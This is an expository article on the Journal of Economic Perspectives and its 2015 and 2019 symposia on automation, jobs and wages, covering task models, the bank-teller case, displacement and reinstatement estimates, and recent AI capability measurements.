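# The Journal of Economic Perspectives on automation, AI and labor

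## The journal and its early work on computers and jobs, 1987–2014

The *Journal of Economic Perspectives* (JEP) is a quarterly journal of the American Economic Association (AEA), the main professional society of economists in the United States. It publishes essays on research and policy for economists outside the author's specialty, though students, officials and reporters read it too. It has published three groups of articles on automation and artificial intelligence, in 2015, 2019 and 2026, and economists still use them to study how machines will affect jobs and wages. How reliable those articles are depends partly on how the editors choose and check them.

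Joseph Stiglitz, Carl Shapiro and Timothy Taylor founded the journal. Stiglitz (2012), in *The Journal of Economic Perspectives and the Marketplace of Ideas*, dates the start of the work to 1984. The AEA had money to spare at the time, and some of its members disliked the direction of its existing journals. Taylor recalls on the blog Conversable Economist, in *On the Job for 100 Issues of JEP* (2012), that it took a year from the start to the first mailing, in the summer of 1987. He has been managing editor ever since, and Taylor (2026) counts the Summer 2026 issue as number 157.

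The JEP's founders thought that economists could no longer read one another's work. In the *Foreword* to the first issue, Stiglitz, Shapiro and Taylor (1987) complained that academic articles assumed readers knew the jargon and mathematics of a subspecialty, while economists who wrote for the general press gave their forecasts and political beliefs but left out their research. They intended the JEP to fill the gap between the two. Stiglitz also wanted to bring theory and policy closer together, and the first issue opened with a symposium (a group of articles on one subject) on the Tax Reform Act of 1986.

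Among the association's other journals, the *American Economic Review* and the four *American Economic Journals* publish original research, and the *Journal of Economic Literature* publishes long surveys. Under its *Guidelines for Proposals*, prospective authors start with a sketch of about ten pages and a list of the main references. The JEP generally publishes neither kind of paper, and its *Editorial Policy* rules out literature reviews, highly mathematical papers and research-heavy papers on narrow topics. A typical issue mixes symposia with single articles. For example, *JEP Fall 2026* (2026) has three papers on higher education, two on private debt, four unconnected articles and Taylor's column of reading recommendations.

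The journal's essays reach a wide audience. Autor (2012), in *The Journal of Economic Perspectives at 100 (Issues)*, found that JEP articles from 2003 to 2007 were cited slightly more often, on average, than articles from the same years in three leading research journals. A search of university websites found JEP articles on course reading lists at 94 of the top 100 American research universities. Free access helps the essays reach readers. David Autor, a labor economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who then edited the journal, says the AEA decided to stop charging online readers in 2010, while Taylor remembers it as 2011. In May 2012 the free archive went back to 1994, and two years later it went back to the first issue.

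### How an article comes about

The journal commissions most of its articles, and in 1987 the associate editors commissioned all of them. Stiglitz calls this an unpleasant decision and would have preferred more openness. But policy questions changed faster than ordinary journals could publish, and commissioning let the editors cover a subject while people were still debating it. For example, they had published a symposium on the economies emerging from communism by the fall of 1991.

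Outsiders can also propose an article. *The Journal of Economic Perspectives Submission Guide* (2026), from Manusights, a company that sells manuscript checks to authors, summarizes the official guidelines. The author emails a proposal, preferably of two to five pages. The editors reply briefly if it is unsuitable. Otherwise they comment on its substance, focus and style, and it may go through several versions before they and the author agree on the shape of the article. The author then has several months to write a draft. The editors comment on it in detail, the managing editor adds a full set of suggested edits, and another round may follow.

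Few articles start this way. In the annual report for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Autor (2014) counted about six such articles among the 41 published in 2013, or 15 percent. According to the guidelines, the historical share is 10 to 15 percent.

The journal edits papers unusually heavily. Stiglitz writes that in the early years "we rewrote large fractions of many of the papers". Authors today must also disclose conflicts of interest, describe any use of AI software in preparing the manuscript and, for empirical work and simulations, provide the data and code needed to repeat the calculations.

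The process does not include the outside referees usual at research journals, where editors send manuscripts to specialists who look for mistakes and advise on publication. Under the *Editorial Policy* of the American Economic Journal: Economic Policy, every manuscript goes through such a review, and authors do not learn the referees' names. The JEP's guidelines describe no such step, and Autor wrote in his report for 2013 that unsolicited submissions get a response but no referee reports. The editors review papers themselves, usually without being specialists in the subject. Autor thinks this is useful because a smart outsider will ask "Why would you assume that?" when a specialist might let the assumption pass.

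Readers of a JEP article can usually count on an author who knows the field, an argument that several careful people have tried to follow and, in recent years, calculations that others can rerun. They cannot assume that an independent specialist has checked a new estimate or derivation. Much of the research that JEP authors describe has been refereed elsewhere, but their interpretation of it has not. Autor's rule of thumb for new empirical results was to combine strong evidence with weak claims. The finding should be almost obvious from a scatter plot or a table of averages, and it should not depend on which control variables the author picked. This rule is sensible for describing the past, but a forecast of AI's effect on employment cannot meet it.

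Who gets invited to write also matters. By Stiglitz's count, slightly fewer than half of the 11 articles in the first issue came from elite universities, and by 2012 the share was nearer two-thirds. He also faults the journal's symposia after the financial crisis for giving too little room to economists who had criticized the prevailing models or called for tighter regulation before the crash. The founders wanted authors with a point of view and expected balance across the collection, not within each article. The editors therefore did not intend a single JEP article to serve as the verdict of the profession.

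### The terms of the argument

A few concepts recur in everything the journal has published on automation, and a restaurant is enough to explain them.

A **task** is a unit of work that produces part of an output, and a job is a bundle of tasks. A waiter may take orders, carry food, calm an angry customer and wipe tables, so a machine that does one of these tasks does not do the waiter's whole job.

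A machine is a **substitute** for labor when it does a worker's task, such as washing dishes, and a **complement** when it makes the worker's remaining tasks more valuable. A better oven may let the same cook make twice as many good meals in an evening, so an hour of the cook's time is worth more to the owner. One machine can be both. A dishwasher replaces an hour of scrubbing, and the rest of the kitchen's work benefits if the kitchen hand spends that hour preparing vegetables.

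**Labor demand** is the amount of work that employers want to buy at a given wage. Suppose a restaurant owner would hire waiters for 100 hours a week at $20 an hour. If tablets at the tables take the orders, the owner may want only 70 hours at that wage. If cheaper meals then bring in more customers, the owner may want 90 hours, or more than 100. Arguments about automation are very often about how much demand recovers in this way.

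The **labor share** is the part of income or value added that goes to workers. If a restaurant sells meals for $1,000 and pays $400 for ingredients and other supplies, its value added is $600. If it pays $420 in wages, the labor share is 70 percent. The share can fall while pay rises. If value added grows to $800 and wages to $480, the staff earn more, but their share falls to 60 percent.

The **elasticity of substitution** measures how easily one input can take the place of another. For machines and workers, economists write it as

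σ = (percentage change in machines per worker) ÷ (percentage change in the wage relative to the price of machines).

Suppose the restaurant spends $100 a day on renting machines and $100 on wages, and the rental price then halves while the wage stays the same. Labor is now twice as expensive relative to machines. If σ is constant, the number of machines per worker is multiplied by 2 to the power σ. If σ is 0.5, the owner uses about 1.4 times as many machines per worker, and labor's share of the combined spending rises from 50 to about 59 percent, because the increase in machines per worker doesn't fully offset the lower rental price. If σ is 2, the owner uses four times as many machines per worker, and labor's share falls to 33 percent. If σ is exactly 1, labor's share stays at 50 percent. The same fall in price can thus raise or lower the labor share, depending on σ, which is hard to measure.

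The idea applies to tasks as well as inputs. More washing up does not make up for a missing cook, so cooking and washing up have a low elasticity of substitution.

### What the journal published on computers before 2015

Before 2015, the JEP's best-known articles on computing were about how computers affect productivity. Autor's list of the forty most-cited articles from the journal's first 25 years includes two that deal directly with information technology, both on this subject. None of the forty is about automation and the number of jobs.

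American firms bought huge quantities of computers through the 1970s and 1980s, but productivity grew slowly. It sped up in the second half of the 1990s. In "The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s" (2000), Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, estimated how much information technology had contributed to the speed-up. They used growth accounting, which credits each input with its growth rate multiplied by its share of total income. For example, if computers earned 2 percent of all income and the stock of computers per hour of work grew by 20 percent a year, they would have added 0.4 percentage points to annual growth in output per hour. Oliner and Sichel attributed about two-thirds of the speed-up to information technology, counting both its use and the faster gains in efficiency among the firms that made computers.

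This calculation assumes that an input's income reflects what it adds to production. It also does little to explain why one firm gains from its computers and another does not. Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt studied that question in "Beyond Computation" (2000), using case studies and data from large firms. It was the more cited of the two articles, with 350 citations by Autor's count. In one case, a manufacturer of medical products installed flexible, computer-controlled machinery but at first gained little from it, because the staff kept working by the rules that had suited the old equipment.

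Firm-level data supported the same conclusion. Over a single year, the gain from computers roughly matched their cost, but over five to seven years it was several times larger, as one would expect if firms needed time to reorganize. Investors also valued a dollar of computer capital at far more than a dollar. Brynjolfsson and Hitt attributed the excess to the new procedures, training and reporting lines that came with the computers but did not appear on balance sheets. That explanation is plausible, but well-run firms may simply buy more computers, and the two explanations are not easy to separate with this kind of data.

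In discussing workers, the article mostly described how computers complemented them. Firms that used more information technology tended to employ more educated people and to leave more decisions to them. The article did not examine what happened to the clerks whose filing and adding the machines took over.

Autor's early contribution, "Wiring the Labor Market" (2001), was about the internet and treated computers more as a marketplace for labor than as a replacement for workers. Autor considered how workers and firms would find each other, how people would work remotely, and how much local conditions would continue to shape the demand for skills. Online job boards made searching easier, which should produce better matches, but they also made applying easier, so an employer might receive many applications from people who were unsuitable or not very interested. An online résumé can list a degree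 or a job title but shows very little about motivation. Autor therefore expected more business for intermediaries who could vouch for applicants.

Together, these three articles gave readers in 2015 a good account of why the benefits of computers come slowly, and some idea of which workers computers help. They did not explain in detail which tasks machines take over, or why employment had kept growing as machines took them over.

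According to the author's note in his 2015 article *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, Autor edited the JEP from 2009 to 2014. Enrico Moretti had become editor by the time the article appeared. The journal's most influential statement on automation was therefore written by someone who had just stepped down as its editor, and the journal's editors review articles themselves. This is a good reason to test the article's claims against evidence from elsewhere, though not a reason to think them wrong.

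## The 2015 symposium: why automation had not ended work

Writing in the JEP in 2000, Erik Brynjolfsson mostly described how computers complement workers. By 2014 he was more worried. In *The Second Machine Age*, he and his MIT colleague Andrew McAfee wrote that prospects had never been better for people with special skills or the right education, but had never been worse for those with only ordinary skills, because computers and robots were acquiring those skills so quickly.

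Other economists shared some of this worry. Autor (2014), in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, reports a February 2014 poll of senior professors at elite American universities. 88 percent agreed that automation had not reduced employment in the United States in the past. But 43 percent thought information technology and automation were a central reason median wages had stagnated for a decade, while 28 percent disagreed.

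The JEP published three articles on the subject in its Summer 2015 issue. The longest was *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, which Autor developed from his 2014 paper. By June 2025 the EconPapers index listed 929 citations of Autor's article.

Autor begins by recalling that Americans had feared automation before. In 1964 productivity was rising so fast that people worried demand for labor would not keep up, and President Lyndon Johnson appointed a national commission to study the problem. It concluded in 1966 that "technology eliminates jobs, not work", and argued that unemployment depended far more on the general demand for goods and services than on machines. The commission still thought the disruption serious enough to recommend a guaranteed minimum income for families, government jobs for people who could find no others, and two years of free college.

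Autor's article tries to explain why work had survived so far. He doesn't treat the commission's success as proof that the next wave of automation will turn out the same way, and he writes that no economic law guarantees that every adult can earn a living from "sound mind and good character".

### Why automation can raise the demand for labor

Firms buy most workplace machines to save labor, and the machines usually do so. Farming employed 41 percent of American workers in 1900 and 2 percent in 2000. Autor argues that a machine that takes over some tasks also generally makes the remaining ones more valuable, and that people who consider only the saved labor miss this effect.

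Autor's 2014 paper uses construction as an example. Cranes, excavators and nail guns have greatly reduced the number of workers a given building requires, but these machines produce nothing without workers to guide them. A worker driving a front-end loader can do far more good or harm in a day than one with a shovel, so skill and judgment matter more.

The economist Michael Kremer put the idea into a simple model in 1993. He called it the O-ring model, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Production takes several steps, and a failure at any one of them ruins the product. With five steps, the chance of success is

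P = q₁ × q₂ × q₃ × q₄ × q₅,

where each q is the reliability of one step.

If each of the five steps works 80 percent of the time, P is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. If the worker at the last step improves from 80 to 90 percent, P rises to about 37 percent, a gain of 4 points. If machines take over the first four steps with 99 percent reliability at each, P is about 77 percent with the worker at 80 percent and about 86 percent with the worker at 90 percent. The same improvement now adds almost 10 points. If a working product sells for $1,000, the improvement is worth about $41 per attempt before automation and about $96 after it.

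This result depends on a person still doing the last step. If a machine also does that step with 99 percent reliability, P rises to about 95 percent and the worker's care is worth nothing to the firm. The model therefore explains why partial automation can help workers, but it doesn't predict how long automation will stay partial. Economists in the 2026 symposium built on the same idea in their work on weak links, the tasks that limit output however much the others improve.

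The model also doesn't determine who gets the extra $55. Autor argues that this depends on three factors. The first is which tasks a worker can supply. A construction worker who is expert with a shovel but can't drive an excavator will generally earn less as excavators spread.

Labor supply matters too. If many other people can do the newly valuable task, they will move into the job and hold down its pay. Autor cites an extreme case from Chang-Tai Hsieh and Enrico Moretti, who studied American real estate brokers. When house prices rose, each sale brought in a larger commission, but so many people became brokers that the average broker earned no more than before.

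The remaining factor is demand for the product. If a machine halves the labor needed to make each unit, the industry keeps all its workers only if customers buy twice as many units. Farm productivity rose faster than demand for food, because people eat only so much, and the share of household income spent on food fell. In health care, technology improved too, but the share of income spent on it rose. Even when an industry shrinks, its customers can spend what they save on something else. Cars put blacksmiths and stable hands out of work, but drivers' demand for motels and fast food created new jobs.

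People could have taken all of the gains as free time. Autor calculates that an average American worker in 2015 could have earned the average income of 1915 by working about 17 weeks a year. Hardly anyone chose to do so, and consumption roughly kept pace with income. This is good evidence that people's wants had not run out, but not that satisfying them will always take human labor. Autor discusses models by Jeffrey Sachs and co-authors in which robots enrich one generation of owners while younger people face weaker demand for their work. In these models a suitable tax on capital can leave people better off overall, so Autor considers bad government a greater danger than the machines.

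### The bank tellers

Autor's best-known example comes from the economist James Bessen. The number of automated teller machines (ATMs) in the United States rose from about 100,000 in 1995 to 400,000 in 2010. The number of bank tellers also rose, from 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010, though one might expect the machines to have replaced nearly all of them.

Bessen gave two reasons why ATMs had not ended teller jobs. First, ATMs made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. Between 1988 and 2004, the average branch lost over a third of its tellers, but the number of city branches rose by more than 40 percent. Second, tellers spent less time handling cash and more time selling credit cards, loans and investments.

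The branch figures don't account for the rise in employment. If each branch had two-thirds as many tellers and there were 1.4 times as many branches, the number of tellers would have fallen by about 7 percent (0.67 × 1.4 ≈ 0.93). Both figures are minimums, so the true result could be somewhat higher or lower, but the number of branches would have had to grow by 50 percent just to offset a fall of one-third in tellers per branch. The increase of 50,000 tellers also covers a longer period, and rural branches as well as urban ones. Deregulation let banks open more branches, so it deserves some of the credit that the story gives to ATMs. The labor force grew faster than the number of tellers, so their share of all jobs fell even before 2010.

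Teller employment later fell, which weakens the example. By the early 2020s, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics put the number of tellers at roughly 350,000, about a third below the 2010 level. ATMs had taken over one of the tellers' tasks but left customers with reasons to visit a branch. Banking by phone removed many of those reasons, and banks closed branches. The tellers' experience is still useful evidence that a job can survive for decades after its main task is automated, but it gives little reason to expect the job to survive later technologies.

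Autor had warned against generalizing from the example of bank tellers: "This example should not be taken as paradigmatic". New technology does not necessarily increase employment, he wrote, and some people can lose from it even when others gain. A teller who could count money but was not good at selling was unlikely to do well at a modern bank.

### Polarization and Polanyi's paradox

Autor thought computers had changed the mix of jobs much more than the number of jobs. In 2003 he, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane had called a task "routine" if people understand its steps well enough to write them as a program. Bookkeeping, filing and repetitive assembly work involve many such tasks, often in jobs with middling pay.

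Computers had more trouble with abstract and manual tasks. Abstract tasks require problem-solving, creativity or persuasion, and managers and professionals do many of them. Manual tasks, such as cleaning a room or helping a frail person dress, require adapting to a place or a person. Most people can do them, so they usually pay badly. If computers take over the routine tasks in between, employment should grow at the top and bottom of the pay scale and shrink in the middle, a pattern economists call polarization.

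The American data are consistent with this account. Sales, office, production and machine-operating jobs fell from 60 percent of employment in 1979 to 49 percent in 2007 and 46 percent in 2012. Between 1993 and 2010, the share of middle-paid jobs also fell in all 16 European countries that Autor compares, by about 5 percentage points in Portugal and 15 in Ireland. Such a widespread decline suggests a common cause, and computers are a plausible one, though trade and the movement of work abroad also affected many of these countries.

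Pay followed the pattern less closely. The abstract of Autor's article describes polarization as wage gains at the top and the bottom, but his figures support this mainly for the 1990s. Between 1999 and 2007, low-paid service jobs grew faster than any others, while wages in them generally fell. Autor had a "strong hunch" that workers who had lost middle-skill jobs, or could no longer find them, had moved into service work and held down wages there.

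Highly skilled occupations grew much more slowly after 2000, which was also a problem for the theory. The slowdown might have meant that computers were starting to replace professionals, but Autor doubted this because firms weren't buying enough computers. Investment in information equipment and software was 3.5 percent of GDP in early 2014, no higher than in 1995. His argument is weakened by the enormous fall in the price of computing, which he notes elsewhere in the article, because the same share of GDP bought far more of it. He more convincingly suggested the bursting of the dot-com bubble, the financial crisis and competition from China as other possible causes.

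Autor expected many tasks to stay with people because of a constraint he called Polanyi's paradox, after the philosopher Michael Polanyi's 1966 remark, "We can know more than we can tell." People can recognize a bird from a glimpse, crack an egg into a bowl or write a persuasive paragraph without being able to state the rules they follow. A programmer who can't state the rules can't write them into a program.

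He saw two ways around it. One is to simplify the surroundings until a rigid machine can work in them. In warehouses using the Kiva system, which Amazon bought in 2012, robots carry shelves across a flat floor and people pick the goods off them. Google's self-driving car then relied on detailed maps prepared by hand, and it needed its human operator when the road differed from the map.

The other approach is machine learning. Instead of writing rules for what makes something a chair, engineers give a program many labeled pictures, from which it derives a statistical rule. Autor knew that the field was moving fast and called the systems of 2015 prototypes, but he found them "typically only so-so". He suspected that a program might never account for the fact that people make chairs to sit on.

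He predicted that polarization would not continue indefinitely, because many middle-skill jobs, such as radiology technician, electrician and plumber, combine technical tasks with dealing with people, and separating the two would lower the quality of the work. He also expected flexibility, judgment and common sense to remain very hard to automate.

### The companion articles

*The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth 2015) recounts how predictions that machines would end work had repeatedly failed. In 1821 David Ricardo, a leading economist of the time, changed his mind and decided that machinery could hurt workers as a class. Mass unemployment did not follow, partly because new products created occupations that nobody had foreseen, such as telegraph operator. (The 2019 symposium called this kind of gain in labor demand the reinstatement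 effect.) But the transition was hard. Factories wiped out the trade of the handloom weavers, and by one estimate British wages rose by less than 30 percent between the 1780s and the mid-1850s, a period longer than a working life. The three historians conclude that most workers will still have useful tasks in the future because of comparative advantage, the principle that people gain by specializing in what they do relatively best, even if a machine could do everything better. But the principle does not guarantee any minimum level of pay for those tasks, and they accept that some workers may need income support.

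Gill Pratt, an engineer who had run a robotics competition for DARPA, the US military's research agency, expected much more from machines in the near future. His article, "Is a Cambrian Explosion Coming for Robotics?", compares the change he expected to the rapid diversification of animal life about half a billion years ago. *Robotics someone who ran DARPA's robotics challenge looks ahead* (2015) lists the eight trends behind his forecast, including better batteries and cheaper computing, data storage and wireless communication. Pratt expected robots to learn from huge sets of examples and to share what they learned over the internet. According to a passage quoted in the blog post *A robot Cambrian explosion*, people communicate at about 10 bits per second and computers at over a billion, roughly 100 million times faster. Taylor noted on Conversable Economist that robots could store and match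 memories but still could not turn examples into general understanding. Pratt did not say when they would be able to. As the journalist Hsu reports in *What a Robot 'Cambrian Explosion' Means*, he thought that advance could leave many people jobless in a short time, and one remedy he considered was giving everyone a share in the ownership of robots.

### How the forecasts held up

Autor was right that polarization would end, but it did not end as he expected. David Deming, Christopher Ong and Lawrence Summers, in *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market* (2025), found that American employment had stopped polarizing. Low-paid service jobs were no longer growing, and employment was shifting toward highly paid occupations. Many of the mixed jobs that Autor listed have survived, as he said they would, but middle-paid work as a whole has kept declining.

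His forecast about judgment and common sense has proved less accurate. One of his examples of a task that people understand only tacitly was writing a persuasive paragraph, which language models now do routinely. Autor has revised his view. In a 2024 essay, *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*, he wrote that older computers were excellent at routine procedures and bad at anything requiring tacit knowledge, and that AI has the opposite strengths. He still saw an opportunity for the middle class, because AI might help people with less training do some of the work of doctors, lawyers and other experts.

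Progress since then has been fast. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can complete by how long the same tasks took human testers. In its original chart, that length doubled every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November 2026. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting.

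The trend in task lengths is more certain than the lengths themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the task lengths wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

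Performance on these tests may also overstate what AI can do in a workplace. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared task lengths projected from METR's trend with figures from inside AI companies. At a success rate of 80 percent, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This is stronger evidence against careless extrapolation than against METR's own measurements, but an employer deciding whether to replace someone will care about how AI performs on messier workplace tasks.

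Autor's forecast is most accurate for tasks where nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is good. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model by trial and error on mathematics or code because a computer can mark the result, but it may take years to find out whether a new research direction is good. A model can learn a skill that nobody can put into words if it gets enough examples or a reliable score, so the difficulty is no longer quite the one Polanyi described.

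METR's results apply mostly to the abstract tasks of programmers and researchers, the group Autor expected computers to help most, and much less to cleaners, home health aides and other workers whose tasks he called manual. Programmers and researchers may still gain while AI does only part of their job, as in the O-ring model. But in 2015 Autor could point to a technical barrier that protected the rest of the job, and much of that barrier is now gone.

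## The 2019 symposium: how automation removes tasks and new tasks restore them

Autor explained in 2015 how a worker can gain when machines take over part of a job, but he had no formula for whether labor as a whole gains or loses. The JEP returned to the subject with three articles in its Spring 2019 issue. In the longest, *Automation and New Tasks*, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo (2019) derived such a formula and used it to study why American labor demand had grown so slowly since the late 1980s.

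### A row of tasks

In their model, all the tasks that go into an industry's output lie on a line from N − 1 to N, so the line's length is always 1. The tasks at which machines are best relative to people are at the left end, and those at which people are best relative to machines are at the right end. Capital (machines and software) does every task to the left of a threshold, I, and labor does every task to the right.

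Suppose the row runs from 0 to 1 and the threshold is at 0.40, so labor does 60 percent of the tasks. Engineers then find a way to automate a few more, which moves the threshold to 0.43 and leaves labor with 57 percent of the tasks. This loss of tasks causes the displacement effect.

New tasks enter at the right end, where people have the advantage. If they extend the row to 1.03, the oldest tasks, between 0 and 0.03, drop out of production. Machines were doing those, so labor again does 60 percent of the tasks, a gain called the reinstatement effect.

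Labor's share of income follows from its share of tasks and from prices:

s = 1 ÷ {1 + [(1 − Γ) ÷ Γ] × [(R ÷ Aᴷ) ÷ (W ÷ Aᴸ)]^(1 − σ)}

Here s is the labor share of value added. Γ (gamma) is labor's share of tasks, adjusted for how productive labor and capital are at each task, and in the simplest case it equals N − I. W is the wage and R is the cost of using a unit of capital. Aᴸ and Aᴷ measure how productive labor and capital are across all their tasks, so W ÷ Aᴸ is the cost of a unit of effective work by people and R ÷ Aᴷ is the cost of the same amount by machines. σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

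The formula separates two kinds of progress that people often confuse. Suppose Γ is 0.60, σ is 0.8, and effective work costs the same from machines as from people, so that s is 60 percent. If machines become twice as cheap at the tasks they already do, s rises to about 63 percent, because the economy can't easily replace people's tasks with more of the machines' tasks. If machines instead take over some of people's tasks and Γ falls to 0.57, s falls to 57 percent. Older models mostly treated technology as making capital or labor more productive at everything it does, so they had no good way to represent a machine taking over a person's task.

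### Why mediocre machines do the most harm

Total pay equals value added multiplied by the labor share. Automation lowers the labor share, but it also makes production cheaper and raises output, which is called the productivity effect. Workers as a group earn more if the productivity effect outweighs the fall in the labor share, and less if it doesn't.

When σ is exactly 1, the price term in the formula drops out and labor's share of income equals its share of tasks. An economy that produces $1,000 and has labor doing 60 percent of tasks therefore pays workers $600. Suppose automation cuts labor's share of tasks to 57 percent. If output rises by 2 percent, to $1,020, total pay is 57 percent of that, or about $581, a fall of 3 percent. If output rises by 8 percent, to $1,080, total pay is about $616, a rise of 3 percent. Total pay stays at $600 if output grows by a little over 5 percent.

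The size of the output gain depends on how much cheaper the machine is than the person it replaces. If a machine does $20 worth of work for $19, a firm will still buy it and the worker loses the task, but the economy saves only $1. A machine that does the same work for $5 also displaces the worker, but it saves $15, which someone will spend on other goods and services that people help to produce. Acemoglu and Restrepo called the first kind of machine a "so-so" technology. Supermarket self-checkout is a plausible example, since the shop saves a cashier's wage largely by having customers do the scanning.

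A brilliant machine can therefore threaten workers less than a mediocre one, but only if both take over the same number of tasks, and a brilliant machine may well take over many more. The model covers total pay, so a 3 percent fall could mean lower wages, fewer jobs or some of each.

### Seventy years of American data

Acemoglu and Restrepo applied the model to the United States using government figures on value added and pay in about 60 industries. They divided the growth of total pay per head of population into several parts, the largest of which was the growth of output per head. Two other parts were the movement of activity between industries with high and low labor shares, and the effect of changing wages and capital costs within each industry, calculated with σ at 0.8. They attributed the rest to changes in the mix of tasks.

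This remainder gives only the net effect of automation and new tasks. To separate them, the two economists assumed that in any five-year period an industry either automates or adds new tasks. They counted a fall in an industry's remainder as displacement and a rise as reinstatement.

| Effect on total pay per head, percent a year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity effect | +2.4 | +1.5 |
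| Displacement effect | −0.48 | −0.70 |
| Reinstatement effect | +0.47 | +0.35 |

New tasks offset almost all of the labor demand lost to automation in the four decades after 1947, but only half of it in the next three decades. The shortfall of 0.35 percent a year adds up to about 10 percent of labor demand over those 30 years. Displacement accelerated most in manufacturing.

Yet the task balance accounts for the smaller part of the slowdown. It worsened by about a third of a percentage point a year between the two periods, while the productivity effect weakened by almost a full point. The two may be related, since a run of so-so technologies would displace a lot of labor while raising productivity only a little. But productivity can slow for many other reasons, and the decomposition can't separate these from so-so automation.

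### The trouble with inferring tasks from pay

Nobody in this exercise observed a task. Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred changes in tasks from labor shares, and other forces also move labor shares.

Suppose a firm pays its workers $60 and has value added of $100. It buys its main competitor and raises its prices, so its value added grows to $105 with the same staff doing the same work. Its labor share falls from 60 to 57 percent, as in the automation example above, and the method would record displacement even though the firm has automated nothing.

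Labor's share of American income has in fact fallen. By 2022 it was at its lowest since the Great Depression, according to Loukas Karabarbounis's review of the evidence for the JEP, *Perspectives on the Labor Share* (2024). He discussed technology as a cause, along with changes in product, labor and capital markets, and examined how the decline relates to higher markups of prices over costs, industrial concentration and globalization. In *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*, Grossman and Oberfield (2021) observed that the published explanations, added together, account for the decline many times over.

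Acemoglu and Restrepo anticipated part of the objection. They checked their remainders against separate measures of technology and found that the task mix had moved against labor in industries that adopted more robots or had started with more routine jobs. It had moved in labor's favor where more new job titles appeared, or where employment grew in occupations new to the industry. Their results also did not depend much on the value of σ.

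These checks make it hard to believe that the remainders are only market power or mismeasurement, but they are less useful for judging how large the effects were. Robots could explain why the labor share fell more in one industry than in another even if something else had lowered the share in every industry. The estimates are therefore better evidence that displacement outpaced reinstatement after 1987 than that the gap was 0.35 percent a year. The assumption about five-year periods adds another error, because the estimates understate both displacement and reinstatement when an industry automates and adds tasks in the same period.

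### Direct evidence on new tasks

Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *New Frontiers*, identified new kinds of work without using labor shares. They compared successive editions of the reference books that US Census Bureau clerks use to classify the jobs people write on their forms. Each edition lists about 35,000 occupational titles. When clerks keep finding a job title that matches none of them, managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. Additions include "airplane designer" in 1950, "mental-health counselor" in 1970 and "artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000. The researchers removed titles that only reworded old ones.

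They estimated that about 60 percent of Americans employed in 2018 had job titles added since 1940. The share was 74 percent among professionals and 46 percent among production workers.

The 60 percent figure is rough because the Census Bureau does not report how many people hold each title. If 40 of an occupation's 100 titles were new and it employed a million people, the researchers counted 400,000 of them as doing new work. Records from 1940, which do include individual titles, only partly support this approach. Occupations with more new titles employed more people, but employment rose less than one for one with new titles. Some of the work counted as new also wasn't, since there were sommeliers long before the title entered the index in 2010.

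To find out where new job titles come from, Autor and colleagues then used software to compare the text of American patents since 1920 with descriptions of occupations. If a patent resembled the tasks workers do, they classed it as automation. For example, a 1976 patent for automatic mail processing matched mail handlers. If a patent resembled what an occupation produces, they classed it as augmentation, as with a patent for strengthening fingernails, which matched the occupation that includes nail technicians. A patent could fall into both classes or neither.

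New job titles appeared where there was more augmentation, and automation did not predict them. Employment grew in occupations exposed to augmentation and shrank in those exposed to automation. The same pattern held when the researchers used only the variation in exposure that came from breakthrough inventions two decades earlier, which makes it less likely that the pattern arose because growing occupations attracted inventors.

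This supports the central idea of the 2019 model with entirely different data. The researchers also found that automation had hurt labor demand more since 1980 than before, while augmentation had not helped it more, but they warned that their measures were too imprecise to settle this. Before 1980, much of the new work was in middle-paid factory and office jobs. Afterward, it was mostly in well-paid professions and, for people without a college education, in low-paid personal and health services. So even if new tasks replace all the lost ones, they may go to different people or pay much less.

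The symposium included direct evidence from the nineteenth century. Atack, Margo and Rhode (2019), in *"Automation" of Manufacturing in the Late Nineteenth Century*, digitized an 1899 government study that compared hand and machine production of more than 600 manufactured goods, task by task. Making a pair of men's laced shoes took 72 tasks by hand and 173 in a factory, including firing the steam engine. On average, machine production took about a seventh of the time. Only 4 percent of hand tasks disappeared altogether, while a third of the machine tasks were new. Atack and colleagues concluded that new tasks had raised labor demand, because they took up 16 percent of machine time while the abandoned tasks had taken up only 3 percent of hand time. But these are shares of very different totals. If a product took 100 hours by hand and 14 by machine, the abandoned tasks had used about 3 hours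 and the new ones used about 2. Factory employment grew mostly through the productivity effect, as people bought many times more goods.

The three historians also pointed out that the model leaves out the division of labor. In the model, the same person could do the tasks before and after automation, but in practice a factory hand who knew one or two operations replaced an artisan who knew them all. *De-skilling* (Atack, Margo and Rhode 2023), a later study of the same data, found that powered machinery caused this loss of skill.

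### Task models and AI

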